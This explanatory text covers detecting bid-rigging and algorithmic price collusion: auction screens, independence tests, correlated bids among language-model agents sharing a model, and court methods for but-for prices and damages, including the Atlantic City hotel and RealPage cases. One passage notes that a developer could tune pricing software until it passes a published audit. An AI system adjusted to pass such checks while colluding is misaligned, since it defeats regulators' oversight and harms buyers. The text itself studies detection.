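Some behaviour is suspicious whatever the seller's costs are. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found an example in Japanese procurement auctions, where the lowest bidder wins the contract and receives the amount it bid. There tended to be few losing bids just above the winning bid, so the winner could often have asked for slightly more and still won. A firm bidding for its own profit would not keep passing up that money, whatever the work cost.

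Muto (2025) offers a reason for a cartel to leave such a gap. If bidders can make mistakes, or officials also score the quality of each offer, the cartel's chosen winner might lose by accident. A wide gap makes that less likely. In collusive Japanese auctions, the gap was larger when officials scored quality than when only price counted.

To turn the pattern into a test, let D₀ be the share of bids that won and D₁ the share that would have won if every bid had been higher by a fraction ρ. With unlimited data, the formula in the online appendix, *Supplement to "Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions"*, implies that the share of competitive bids is at most

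1 − [D₁ × (1 + ρ) − D₀]/ρ,

as long as the term in square brackets is positive. Otherwise, all the bids could be competitive.

Suppose each auction has four bidders, so 25 percent of bids win. If raising bids by 1 percent would lose no contracts, at most 75 percent of bids can be competitive. If the raise would reduce the winning share to 24.8 percent, the limit is 95 percent. Knowing something about costs makes the test stricter. If the investigator can rule out markups above 50 percent of cost, 3ρ replaces ρ in the formula, and the limit falls from 95 to 82 percent.

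The test allows each firm's costs to differ from one auction to the next, whereas the calibrated-regret audit assumes a fixed cost. It also allows bidders to have any information about their rivals, provided their beliefs are right on average. The investigator needs every firm's bids and the auction's rules to calculate who would have won at a different bid. Markets for competing products have no such rules, so the same approach would require a demand model there.

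The approach has another limitation for pricing agents. The Japanese winners would have gained by raising their bids, whatever their costs were. Sellers that keep prices too high would usually gain by cutting them, but a high enough cost can always explain why they don't. The appendix shows the same asymmetry for bids, where a test based on a 1.5 percent cut can't rule out competition unless the investigator assumes markups are above about 1.5 percent.

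Considering bid increases and cuts together can reveal more than considering either alone. In an example from the appendix, 25 percent of bids win, 65 percent would win if they were 1.5 percent lower, and every markup is at least 3 percent. Competition can explain why firms didn't bid higher only if at least 25 percent of bids have the lowest cost the investigator allows, and why they didn't bid lower only if about 78 percent have the highest. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some of the bids can't be competitive.

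### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

*Data Driven Regulation*, an earlier version of work by Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, calls such screens "safe tests" because competitive bidders always pass, though colluding bidders may pass too. The calibrated-regret audit puts more of the burden on the seller, since an honest firm can fail if it has too few records or its software learns badly.

Hartline and colleagues don't see it as a serious problem that poor learners fail the audit. They argue that firms use pricing software to make money and that many algorithms that optimise well are available, so a firm has no good business reason to use one that doesn't. This argument is less convincing when bad software is profitable, as it was for Cho and Williams's sellers. Requiring firms to replace such software would still protect buyers, but failing the audit would be poor evidence that a firm had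 coordinated with anyone.

Safe tests have the opposite weakness, since colluding firms can learn to pass them. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, applied a different test to most of the construction projects that Japan's national government put out to tender from 2003 to 2006. They examined the new bids that firms submitted when no initial bid had met the reserve price. About 1,000 firms behaved in ways inconsistent with competition. These firms had won about 7,600 projects, nearly a fifth of the total, worth $8.6 billion.

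In later work, Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms after an intervention and found that their new bids passed a test for bid-rigging. Other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it. Pricing software could make such concealment easier, because a developer could run a published audit on its own program and adjust it until it passed.

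## What does independence look like when agents share a model or an operator?

The calibrated-regret audit examines one seller's records at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking each agent's prices separately can miss coordination altogether. Economists who study bid-rigging have long compared firms with each other instead. Their benchmark is statistical independence, which means that one firm's bid should not help predict another's after controlling for public information. Two bidding agents that run on the same language model may fail that test even if their owners have never been in contact.

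### Tests for rigged bids

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied auctions for state highway contracts. Several members of a cartel bid on most jobs, but all except one submitted phony higher bids. The ranking of bids was related to costs among firms outside the cartel but not among the cartel's higher bids, because a phony bid only has to be high enough to lose.

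The comparison was possible because some firms had stayed out of the cartel. Porter and Zona (1999) again used a control group in *Ohio School Milk Markets* and estimated that collusion had raised prices by about 6.5 percent.

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, set out two conditions that competing firms' bids should meet if each firm's private cost information is unrelated to its rivals':

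- **Conditional independence:** once the investigator accounts for publicly known cost factors, such as each firm's distance from the job, the firms' bids are unrelated.
- **Exchangeability:** costs matter but names don't. If two firms swapped costs, they would swap bidding behaviour, and a firm would respond to a nearby rival in the same way whoever that rival was.

They tested both on contracts for seal coating, a treatment for worn roads, in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They predicted each bid from the firms' distances, spare capacity and local experience, and kept the residual, which is the part of the bid that the prediction didn't explain. For two firms whose residuals have a correlation of r over n shared auctions, the test statistic is

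½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3),

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction rejects independence. Firms 2 and 4 had a correlation of −0.525 over 67 auctions, which gives −4.7. Four of the 23 pairs failed, when chance alone would produce about one failure. Firms 2 and 5 failed the exchangeability test, and the owners of both had been punished for rigging bids in this market in the 1980s.

A negative correlation could come from phony bidding, in which one firm bids high when the other bids low, or from the regression itself. Bajari and Ye gave each auction its own constant to capture costs that all bidders share, which forces the residuals in each auction to add up to zero. With three independent firms whose bids are equally variable, the residuals of every pair would have a correlation of −0.5. Three was the most common number of bidders, so zero was probably the wrong benchmark, and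 the result for firms 2 and 4 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Bajari and Ye also doubted that these firms were colluding, for a different reason. The collusive models implied much higher markups than the two industry experts they asked considered plausible. That put the probability of competition close to 1, although both experts ran firms in the industry and may have had an interest in the answer.

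Passing the tests is only weak evidence against collusion. If every member of a cartel worked out its competitive bid and then multiplied it by 1.1, the bids would still meet both conditions.

### A shared cost that looks like a cartel

Suppose two competing firms bid on many jobs. Each bids 100 plus two adjustments. The first is 3 or −3, depending on a quote from a subcontractor that both firms use. The second is 4 or −4, depending on the firm's own costs, which are unrelated to its rival's. Each adjustment is equally likely to be positive or negative.

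The shared adjustment has a variance of 9 and each firm's own adjustment has a variance of 16, so the correlation between the two firms' bids is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. After 67 shared auctions the test statistic would be 3.0, and the investigator would reject independence. If the investigator then obtained the quotes and subtracted them from the bids, the correlation would disappear. Without the quotes, the investigator can't tell from the bids whether the shared part came from a subcontractor or from a telephone call between the firms.

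Bajari and Ye ran into this problem. Their first regressions left out each firm's experience in the state where the job was, and many pairs failed. They described the pattern to contractors, who immediately suggested the missing variable.

Sometimes no public variable would explain why competitors' bids are correlated. Somaini found that firms' private information about costs was highly correlated in Michigan highway auctions, so honest competitors there could fail a test of independence.

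### Two copies of one model

A shared language model is another possible common cause. To measure its effect, Xu and colleagues made 60 agents by giving three different prompts to each of 20 models from 19 developers. The agents bid in simulated auctions for 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

The researchers then removed the effect of the order's features, such as its size and urgency, and compared the residuals of 60 same-model pairs and 1,710 mixed pairs. They did this for three imaginary auditors with different amounts of information. The table shows the average correlations at a temperature of 0.3.

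| What the auditor accounts for | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with squares and interactions | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

With the best-informed auditor, the 95 percent interval for same-model pairs ran from 0.030 to 0.078. Two copies of one model therefore bid slightly alike even with different prompts, for reasons the order's features don't explain.

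The effect is small. For a single pair with a correlation of 0.053, the test would typically need about 1,400 shared auctions to reject independence. The effect varied by developer, from 0.17 to −0.05, and weakened as temperature rose. With the best-informed auditor, the average was clearly above zero only at a temperature of 0.3. It was 0.009 at 0.6 and slightly negative at 1.0. The 20 models included old, small ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may behave differently.

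Studies of forecasting report much higher correlations, even between models from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that forecasting questions, unlike bids, have a true answer that all competent models approach.

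The correlation probably also reflects how the study measured errors. It defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently said 70 percent every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. This makes a high correlation between forecasting errors weak evidence that the models share a flaw.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that nobody can measure excess agreement without first deciding how much agreement to expect. Suppose two models each answer 75 percent of questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree (both be right or both be wrong) on 62.5 percent of questions. If instead half the questions were so easy that both models always got them right, and each model had an independent 50 percent chance on the rest, they would agree on 75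 percent of questions without having anything in common.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in data on 72 language models, most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough account of hidden factors can explain any correlation. The estimate also depends on which models the investigator includes. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when compared only with each other, because the method counted any question they all got wrong as hard. Their similarity appeared only when the data included other developers' models.

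The same thing could happen in a market where every seller uses the same model. If all the agents raise their prices on the same day, an investigator may conclude that demand was strong. The investigator could only find out that this was wrong by comparing their prices with those of sellers that use different software.

### How much correlation is ordinary?

Xu and colleagues studied how correlated bidders are in a real market on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records transactions in blocks. Specialist firms called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 bidders.

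Suppose an authority flags every pair of bidders whose residual correlation exceeds some threshold. If honest bidders were independent, a threshold as low as about 0.026 would keep false alarms rare after 20,000 shared auctions, even with many pairs to check.

The actual bidders were far from independent. After removing pairs that ownership labels traced to a single operator, the authority would need a threshold of 0.81 to flag only 5 percent of ordinary pairs. If it also removed pairs that submitted bids at the same moments, the threshold would fall to 0.50.

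More data didn't solve the problem. Before removing any pairs, the researchers took 55 pairs that had shared at least 3,000 auctions and repeated the calculation with smaller samples. They also shuffled the bids to show what correlation chance alone would produce. The table gives the correlation that 5 percent of pairs exceeded.

| Auctions used | Shuffled bids | Actual bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
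| 300 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Correlations produced by chance shrink as the number of auctions grows, but the actual ones hardly change because chance didn't produce them. Builders probably respond to information missing from public data, as the two firms did with their subcontractor's quote. Public data left 44.5 percent of the variation between bidders unexplained.

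An authority that used a very high threshold would still flag some of the wrong pairs. Five pairs had correlations of up to 0.992 and rarely took the lead from each other. Each of those pairs belonged to one operator, which may lawfully bid under several names.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Builders don't use language models, so only an argument connects this market to the experiment with 20 models. The 0.50 figure assumes that bidders who submit at the same moments share infrastructure. If some of them are real competitors, the threshold should be higher. The ownership labels also cover only builders that have won a block.

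Another difficulty is that the "ordinary" pairs are those that nobody had linked to a common operator. If some of them were colluding, the threshold is too high, and the authority would be treating collusion as normal. The observed correlations may therefore be too lenient a benchmark, even though independence is too strict for this market.

### Should the benchmark keep the shared model?

If two firms use the same model, an investigator can imagine the uncoordinated market as one where both firms keep the model but have no contact with each other, or as one where each firm uses a different model. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation is 0.053 under the first benchmark and practically zero under the second.

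The difference could matter more for prices. In a made-up example, two sellers charge 1.80. When rerun without contact, they charge 1.70 with the same model and 1.55 with different models. Contact then accounts for 0.10 of the price, while contact and the shared model together account for 0.25.

For liability, the first benchmark is usually the right one, because two firms that separately buy a popular model haven't made an agreement. An authority that used the second benchmark would blame them for the 0.15 that comes from their supplier's popularity. But if the firms agreed to use the same model, that choice is part of the alleged conduct, and the benchmark should exclude it. The right benchmark therefore depends on how the firms came to share the model, as it does for landlords with common pricing software.

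Correlated bids are not enough to answer that question. *Missing Bids*, a study of procurement auctions, describes screens as a way to find suspicious firms and notes that a successful prosecution needs concrete evidence. A signed declaration may not help much either. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) discusses certificates in which bidders attest that they have not consulted competitors, but two firms with the same model could both sign truthfully.

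The second benchmark is more informative about harm because it counts the whole 0.25. But the investigator has to decide which different models the firms would have used.

In Lee's experiments, the effect of sharing a model depended on which models the sellers would otherwise have used. Lee ran a four-seller market with every pair of models from a set of four, two sellers on each, and then with one seller on each of the four models. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Four DeepSeek sellers had a low profit-gain index, and switching two of them to Gemini would have raised it, so sharing DeepSeek benefited buyers compared with that alternative.

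Other differences between agents have mixed effects. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences in model size alone don't meaningfully deter collusion and can even reinforce it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, agents raised prices by about 22 percent when they were alike and by 7 to 10 percent when they differed.

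An estimate of harm should therefore average over the models that firms in the industry might realistically have bought. But different models don't guarantee independence, since programs that learn at the same time can develop correlated errors even if they share no software.

### Counting decision-makers

Lawful common ownership and conspiracy can look the same in the data, so Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market contains. Using one day of Ethereum data, they measured how counting this way affects the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the bidders' shares and equals 1 when a single bidder has the whole market. They defined a bidder's share as how often it had the leading bid.

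| How bidders are counted | Number | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized bidders that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

Counting known operators instead of names raises the index by 247.5 percent. Also grouping bidders that behave alike brings the increase to 324.5 percent. Most of the increase comes from the ownership labels, which are also more reliable than grouping by behaviour. Grouping by behaviour alone raises the index by 42 to 143 percent, depending on the settings. At one setting, it splits up one operator's five identities and merges two separately labelled operators.

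The number of independent sellers also changes the non-collusive benchmark. In Lee's market, the one-shot Nash price rises from 1.33 to about 1.49 if the four names belong to two operators with two products each, because each operator stops competing with itself. An investigator who counted four sellers would calculate a profit-gain index of about 0.30, even though the two operators hadn't coordinated.

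Operators are easier to count than models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula that gives partial credit to agents that are alike. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, they count as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of a model in their forecasting tests had a correlation of about 0.70, so they counted as 1.4 forecasters. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, and ten agents counted as 2.2. With the 0.053 from Xu and colleagues' bidding experiment, ten copies would count as 6.8.

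The formula measures how much the average of several forecasts improves on a single one. Nobody has shown that it also measures how hard sellers compete. Ten firms using the same model still have separate owners, each of whom can change the prompt or switch model suppliers. Counting by model would also be easy to evade. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent or alter it slightly at almost no cost, and there is no accepted rule for when the result counts as a different agent.

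## How do courts estimate the price without the agreement?

A court that awards damages for price-fixing has to turn the benchmark into a sum of money. Lawyers call this benchmark the but-for price, meaning the price buyers would have paid but for the unlawful agreement. Harrington (2004), in *Post-Cartel Pricing During Litigation*, gives the standard American formula for each period:

damages = (actual price − but-for price) × units sold.

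The difference in brackets is the overcharge. American courts triple the total, though single damages are not uncommon in settlements.

A small error in the but-for price can cause a large error in the damages. If buyers paid 110 and would otherwise have paid 100, an estimate of 105 is only 5 percent too high but halves the award. The formula also ignores people who stopped buying, because they paid no overcharge. In the standard simulated market, a perfect cartel raises the share of customers who buy nothing from 5.7 to 27 percent.

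### Five ways to estimate the but-for price

The most common method compares prices during the conspiracy with prices before or after it. In *Ohio Valley Electric v. General Electric*, which Harrington cites, the buyers pointed out that discounts off the list price averaged 11 percent during the conspiracy and 25.33 percent afterwards. On a list price of 100, they paid 89 instead of 74.67, an overcharge of 19 percent.

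An expert can also use prices from a similar market without a cartel, as Porter and Zona did with school milk in Ohio. The two markets may differ for other reasons, so many experts combine this comparison with one between dates, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the price rises from 10 to 14 in the cartel's city and from 9 to 11 in a comparison city. Comparing dates gives an overcharge of 4, and comparing cities gives 3. Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison city's rise of 2 from the cartel city's rise of 4, which leaves 2. This is right only if prices in the two cities would have risen by the same amount without the cartel. If some of the cartel's customers switched to sellers in the comparison city and pushed up prices there, the true overcharge is more than 2.

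A fourth method adds a normal profit margin to the sellers' costs. If a unit costs 8 and the normal margin is 25 percent of cost, the but-for price is 10. If the normal margin is 35 percent instead, the but-for price is 10.80, and the overcharge for buyers who paid 12 falls from 2 to 1.20. The expert usually takes the normal margin from another firm or period, which raises the same problems as the other comparisons.

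Experts can also simulate the market with an economic model, as researchers do when they calculate the one-shot Nash price. The result depends on how sellers compete in the model. If the price is 10 − Q, where Q is total output, and marginal cost is 2, a cartel charges 6. Two sellers who independently choose quantities would charge 4.67, and price-takers would charge 2. The overcharge is therefore 1.33 if the model assumes the two independent sellers and 4 if it assumes price-takers.

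### A before-and-after regression

Costs and demand change over time, so experts usually run a regression rather than compare average prices. Suppose that in the three quarters before a conspiracy, unit costs were 2, 3 and 4, and prices were 5, 6 and 7. The table below shows the three quarters of the conspiracy.

The average price rose from 6 to 11, but average cost also rose by 2, and sellers would have passed some of that on without the agreement. An expert who treated the whole price increase as overcharge would therefore overstate damages, at 1,350 on the 270 units sold.

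In the forecasting approach, the expert fits a regression to the period without a conspiracy and uses it to predict but-for prices during the conspiracy. Here, the price was cost plus 3 before the conspiracy, so the but-for prices are 7, 8 and 9.

In the dummy-variable approach, the expert fits one regression to all six quarters. It includes a variable D, which is 1 during the conspiracy and 0 otherwise:

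price = a + b × cost + d × D + g × D × cost.

The last term lets costs affect prices differently during the conspiracy. The best fit has a = 3, b = 1, d = 5.5 and g = −0.5, so the overcharge is 5.5 − 0.5 × cost.

| Cost | Actual price | Units sold | But-for price | Overcharge, forecasting | Overcharge, dummy variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
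| 6 | 11 | 100 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Total damages** | | | | **780** | **810** |

The totals differ because the price was 1 above the regression line for the conspiracy period in the middle quarter and 0.5 below it in the other two. Forecasting counts these departures as part of the overcharge, while the dummy-variable approach treats them as chance. McCrary and Rubinfeld (2009), in *Measuring Benchmark Damages in Antitrust Litigation*, prove that the gap between the two totals always equals the sum of these departures, each multiplied by the units sold in that quarter. If sales are constant, the two methods give the same total.

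Some experts leave out the last term of the regression, which forces costs to have the same effect in both periods. In this example, that makes the overcharge 3.5 in every quarter and raises damages to 945.

McCrary and Rubinfeld compared the methods in simulations of 100 periods, with a conspiracy beginning in period 66. When sales fell in response to high prices, forecasting underestimated damages by about 2 percent on average, while the full dummy-variable regression was almost exactly right. The shorter regression overestimated damages by about 9 percent when the effect of costs had changed. McCrary and Rubinfeld recommend the full regression unless the expert has good reason to think the effect of costs was constant.

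In a follow-up with the same main title, *Measuring Benchmark Damages in Antitrust Litigation*, Deng (2020) relaxed McCrary and Rubinfeld's assumption that the control variables were unrelated to unobserved influences on price. Deng also relaxed the assumption that the data are statistically stable over time. With both assumptions relaxed, the advantages of the full regression were less clear, and forecasting was sometimes more robust.

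Forecasting also makes it harder for an expert to choose a convenient model. With enough irrelevant variables, a regression that includes the conspiracy period can fit every price and reduce the estimated damages to zero. McCrary and Rubinfeld suggest choosing the variables using only data from before the conspiracy, then estimating the full regression on all the data. They warn that old data can predict prices poorly in a market that changes quickly. Many markets where firms use learning software are likely to change quickly.

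### When the comparison prices are not competitive

All of these regressions can fail if the conspiracy affected one of the control variables. Harrington cites a case about chicken prices in which the buyers' experts controlled for the amount of chicken produced per person. But a cartel can raise prices by cutting production, so a regression with this control might attribute part of the overcharge to scarcity. Controlling for occupancy could cause the same problem in a case about hotel rooms.

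The comparison period may be unsuitable too. After a cartel breaks up, its members keep selling while the courts work out what they owe, and the courts can use the new prices as evidence of the but-for price. Charging slightly more than the most profitable price reduces a seller's profit very little, but it lowers the damages on every unit the seller sold during the cartel. Harrington proves that firms with this incentive will charge less than the cartel price but more than the non-collusive price.

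The table shows his results for similar products when the cartel lasted six times as long as the litigation. The results are for single damages and a but-for price that gives equal weight to prices from before and after the cartel. The last column follows from the other prices.

| Sellers | Cartel price | True non-collusive price | Price during litigation | Damages avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
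| 2 | 40.62 | 18.18 | 26.28 | 18% |
| 4 | 25.68 | 13.10 | 15.03 | 8% |
| 8 | 17.87 | 11.38 | 11.86 | 4% |

The effect is smaller with more sellers, partly because each has less influence on the average price. For two sellers, Harrington puts the error in the but-for price at 45 percent. That figure is the gap between the litigation-period price and the true non-collusive price, so it applies only if the expert ignores prices from before the cartel. If the expert gives pre-cartel and litigation-period prices equal weight, the but-for price is about 22 percent too high.

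His real example is a cartel that sold graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap, from 1992 to 1997. The average price in 1996 was $1.44 a pound. The estimated overcharge for that year depends heavily on the comparison period.

| Comparison period | Price per pound | Overcharge in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the cartel | $1.00 | $0.44 |
| 1998 | $1.37 | $0.07 |
| Two years after the cartel ended | $1.21 | $0.23 |

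Costs don't seem to explain why prices stayed high. Wages rose, but electricity prices hardly changed and petroleum coke became much cheaper. Harrington couldn't test his explanation directly, because the dates of most private settlements were secret. The firms might also have continued to collude tacitly, or prices might have been unusually low before the cartel.

Prices from before a cartel can also be a poor benchmark. They may be very old, since the 184 discovered cartels in a study Harrington cites had lasted more than seven years on average. Investigators often date the start of a cartel from the first surviving evidence of a meeting. If the firms were already colluding by then, some of the "before" prices are too high.

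Prices from before a cartel can also be too low to use as a benchmark. The price of citric acid fell from about 80 cents a pound to 60 in the 18 months before producers formed a cartel, then returned to 80 over the next 18 months. Buyers were then overpaying by 20 cents a pound if 60 cents was the normal competitive price, but they may have been overpaying by much less if it was the bottom of a temporary price war.

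### The lysine dispute

The economists Lawrence White and John Connor disagreed about the but-for price of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. The FBI raided the lysine cartel in June 1995. White suggested using prices from the last six months of that year to estimate what "the non-conspiring oligopolists might have charged". Connor thought that some collusion might have survived the raid, which would make those prices too high.

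In a hypothetical case, suppose the price was 100 during the cartel and 80 afterwards. The late-1995 benchmark gives an overcharge of 20. If leftover collusion accounted for 10 of the later price, the true overcharge was 30. We can't tell from the prices alone which figure is right. A longer price series might help distinguish Harrington's explanation from Connor's, because the incentive Harrington describes to keep prices high should fade as firms settle their cases, while the tacit collusion Connor describes could continue indefinitely.

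White's wording also raises a legal question, because a few large producers could charge more than the competitive price without conspiring. Harrington asks what the but-for price should be if firms in an industry normally collude tacitly, and says economists have not agreed on an answer. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, argued that the law should treat tacit and explicit collusion alike. Harrington considers this approach too interventionist, because courts would have trouble telling legitimate profit margins from illegitimate ones.

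Where tacit collusion is lawful, the but-for price should include its effect if the lysine producers would have colluded tacitly without holding secret meetings, but not if they learned to do so in the cartel, because without the cartel they would not have learned it.

The same distinction applies to pricing programs. Suppose two firms secretly agree to use Q-learners, and the programs settle at a price of 1.78 in the standard simulated market. If the firms would have bought the same programs independently and reached the same price, the agreement caused no overcharge, even though customers paid about 0.31 more than the one-shot Nash price of 1.473.

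### Programs trained during a conspiracy

Harrington's firms keep their prices high because they know that buyers are suing them. A program that maximises ordinary profit has no such reason unless somebody changes its goal, but it may keep charging a high price after an agreement ends because it has learned to. This is an inference from how pricing programs work, not a finding from a damages case.

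The clearest case is a program that has stopped learning. If two firms end a secret arrangement but leave their trained programs running, prices may not change. An expert who compared prices before and after the arrangement ended would then find no overcharge.

Retraining might not solve the problem immediately. Suppose two sellers have been charging 1.78 in the standard market. After their agreement ends, each retrains its program to find the most profitable price, using perfect information about demand but old data on its rival. Each program therefore calculates the best price against a rival charging 1.78, and both sellers now charge about 1.61. An expert who used 1.61 as the but-for price would estimate an overcharge of 0.17 instead of 0.31.

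If both sellers then retrain on the new prices, they charge 1.53, then 1.50 after another round. The contamination fades quickly here because the programs choose the best reply to the latest price. Programs that learn by trial and error might take much longer or start to collude again.

Harrington considers a remedy for strategic pricing, in which the expert estimates each firm's but-for price from prices before the cartel and the other firms' prices after it. A firm then can't reduce its own damages by charging more after the cartel ends. But the other firms' prices could still be too high if all the firms' programs had learned from the same collusive period.

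Data from before the agreement avoid this problem. But if the firms adopted the software when they began to coordinate, the difference in prices would also include the software's own effect.

### What a damages estimate has to prove

American courts require the estimate to match the legal claim. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers in the Philadelphia area gave four explanations of how Comcast had raised prices. The trial court accepted only one for the class action, but the subscribers' expert had estimated the combined effect of all four at about $875 million. The Supreme Court rejected the model because it did not isolate the harm from that one explanation.

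In a claim about pricing software, if the alleged wrong is that competitors pooled confidential data, the but-for market should include the software but not the pooled data. A comparison with prices from before the firms adopted the software would also count its lawful effects, such as faster reactions to demand, which the econometric study of apartment rents found could be large. To follow *Comcast*, an expert would have to separate those effects from the effects of pooling data.

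Courts accept more uncertainty about the amount of harm than about whether the defendant broke the law. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed a reasonable estimate of damages because a wrongdoer should bear the risk of the uncertainty it created. The European Union's 2014 directive on antitrust damages lets national courts estimate the harm when a claimant has shown that it was harmed but calculating the exact amount is practically impossible or excessively difficult. Under the directive, courts also presume that cartels cause harm, though a defendant can try to prove otherwise.

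These rules help only after the claimant has established a violation. American courts treat an agreement among competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, so a claimant with emails or a confession showing such an agreement doesn't need a benchmark to prove liability. Without such evidence, the benchmark may be part of the argument that an agreement existed. Uncertainty about the but-for price then affects liability as well as damages, and the court can't resolve it against the defendant because it hasn't yet found a violation.

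### The same hotel software in two courts

The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) shows how a court can use a rough benchmark to infer an agreement. Hotel guests sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, the company behind the pricing program Rainmaker. They allege that the hotels gave Rainmaker confidential price and occupancy data, and that it used the combined data to recommend room rates, which the hotels accepted 90 percent of the time.

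The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and could still set their own prices. The appeals court revived it on July 29, 2026. At this stage, the judges had to assume that the guests' factual claims were true and decide only whether those claims made an agreement plausible.

Under American law, similar pricing by competitors isn't enough to show an agreement, so plaintiffs need additional evidence, known as plus factors. One is conduct against a firm's own interests, which one court defined as conduct that would be "irrational assuming that the defendant operated in a competitive market". This test compares the firm's conduct with a competitive benchmark, though judges usually apply it without calculating a competitive price.

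The benchmark in this case was the hotels' own past prices and occupancy. According to the complaint, casinos used to sell rooms cheaply to attract gamblers. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell 8 percent while room revenue rose about 22 percent. In 2022, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. The court reasoned that a casino-hotel with more empty rooms should cut its rates unless it knows its competitors won't do the same. It said this supported an inference of collusion and that "we can think of no other explanation".

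Other explanations are possible. American consumer prices rose by roughly 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, which would account for more than half of the later increase in room rates. The hotels may also have been charging too little before, as human landlords did during the recovery. If so, better software would have raised rates and left more rooms empty without any coordination. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, opened its hotel in 2018 and may have taken guests from the others, although a new competitor should also have pushed their rates down.

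Gambling may have become less important to the hotels as well. The opinion cites official reports showing that gambling's share of the casino industry's revenue fell from about 72 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. A casino that depends less on gambling has less reason to discount its rooms. But the higher room rates would also have changed these shares, so the figures don't show which change came first.

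The guests didn't yet have to rule out these explanations, so none of them makes the court's decision wrong. The court noted that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage.

The timing would be a more serious problem for a damages estimate. The alleged break in prices came after 2017, but the hotels had adopted Rainmaker products at various times between 2004 and 2018, so the "before" period includes hotels that were already using the software. *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026) incorrectly describes the change as a departure from trends that preceded the software. The court reasoned that a learning program might begin to support collusion only after more competitors had joined and the technology had improved. That is possible, but to choose a clean comparison period, an expert would still need evidence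 of when coordination began.

Las Vegas is an obvious comparison market, but hotels there also used Cendyn's software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused the hotels of a similar conspiracy. *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the trial judge dismissed the claim mainly because the guests had not alleged that the program pooled confidential data. The hotels had also adopted the software over about ten years and often ignored its recommendations. The guests didn't dispute the pooling point on appeal, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

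The two appeals courts therefore reached opposite results for the same software but didn't necessarily disagree about the law. Kully and Kadoura see an emerging consensus that the claim can proceed if competitors knowingly contributed confidential data to a common pool that the software used to recommend prices. They think the Third Circuit read the Atlantic City complaint generously because the court was suspicious of pricing algorithms in general. Neither court estimated what the price would have been without the alleged agreement.

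### The RealPage settlements

The tenants' case against RealPage and its customers has led to large settlements, but these don't reveal a but-for price either. In October 2025, Greystar, the largest American landlord, and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar (Rico, 2025). Settlements with eleven more landlords, who did not admit liability, reached the court in May 2026 and brought the total to nearly $360 million, according to Multifamily Dive. A hearing on final approval is scheduled for October 15, 2026, according to the tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld.

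Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies that renters across the country overpaid by about the settlement total in three and a half months of 2019. But a settlement depends on the chance of losing as well as the likely damages. A payment of $360 million could reflect a 36 percent chance of having to pay $1 billion or a 10 percent chance of having to pay $3.6 billion. The total also covers only the landlords who settled.

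RealPage reached a separate settlement with the US Department of Justice in November 2025. CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M* reports that it paid no financial penalty, and National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes RealPage's lawyer denying any wrongdoing. ProPublica reports that the company agreed to stop collecting confidential information through market surveys and to remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

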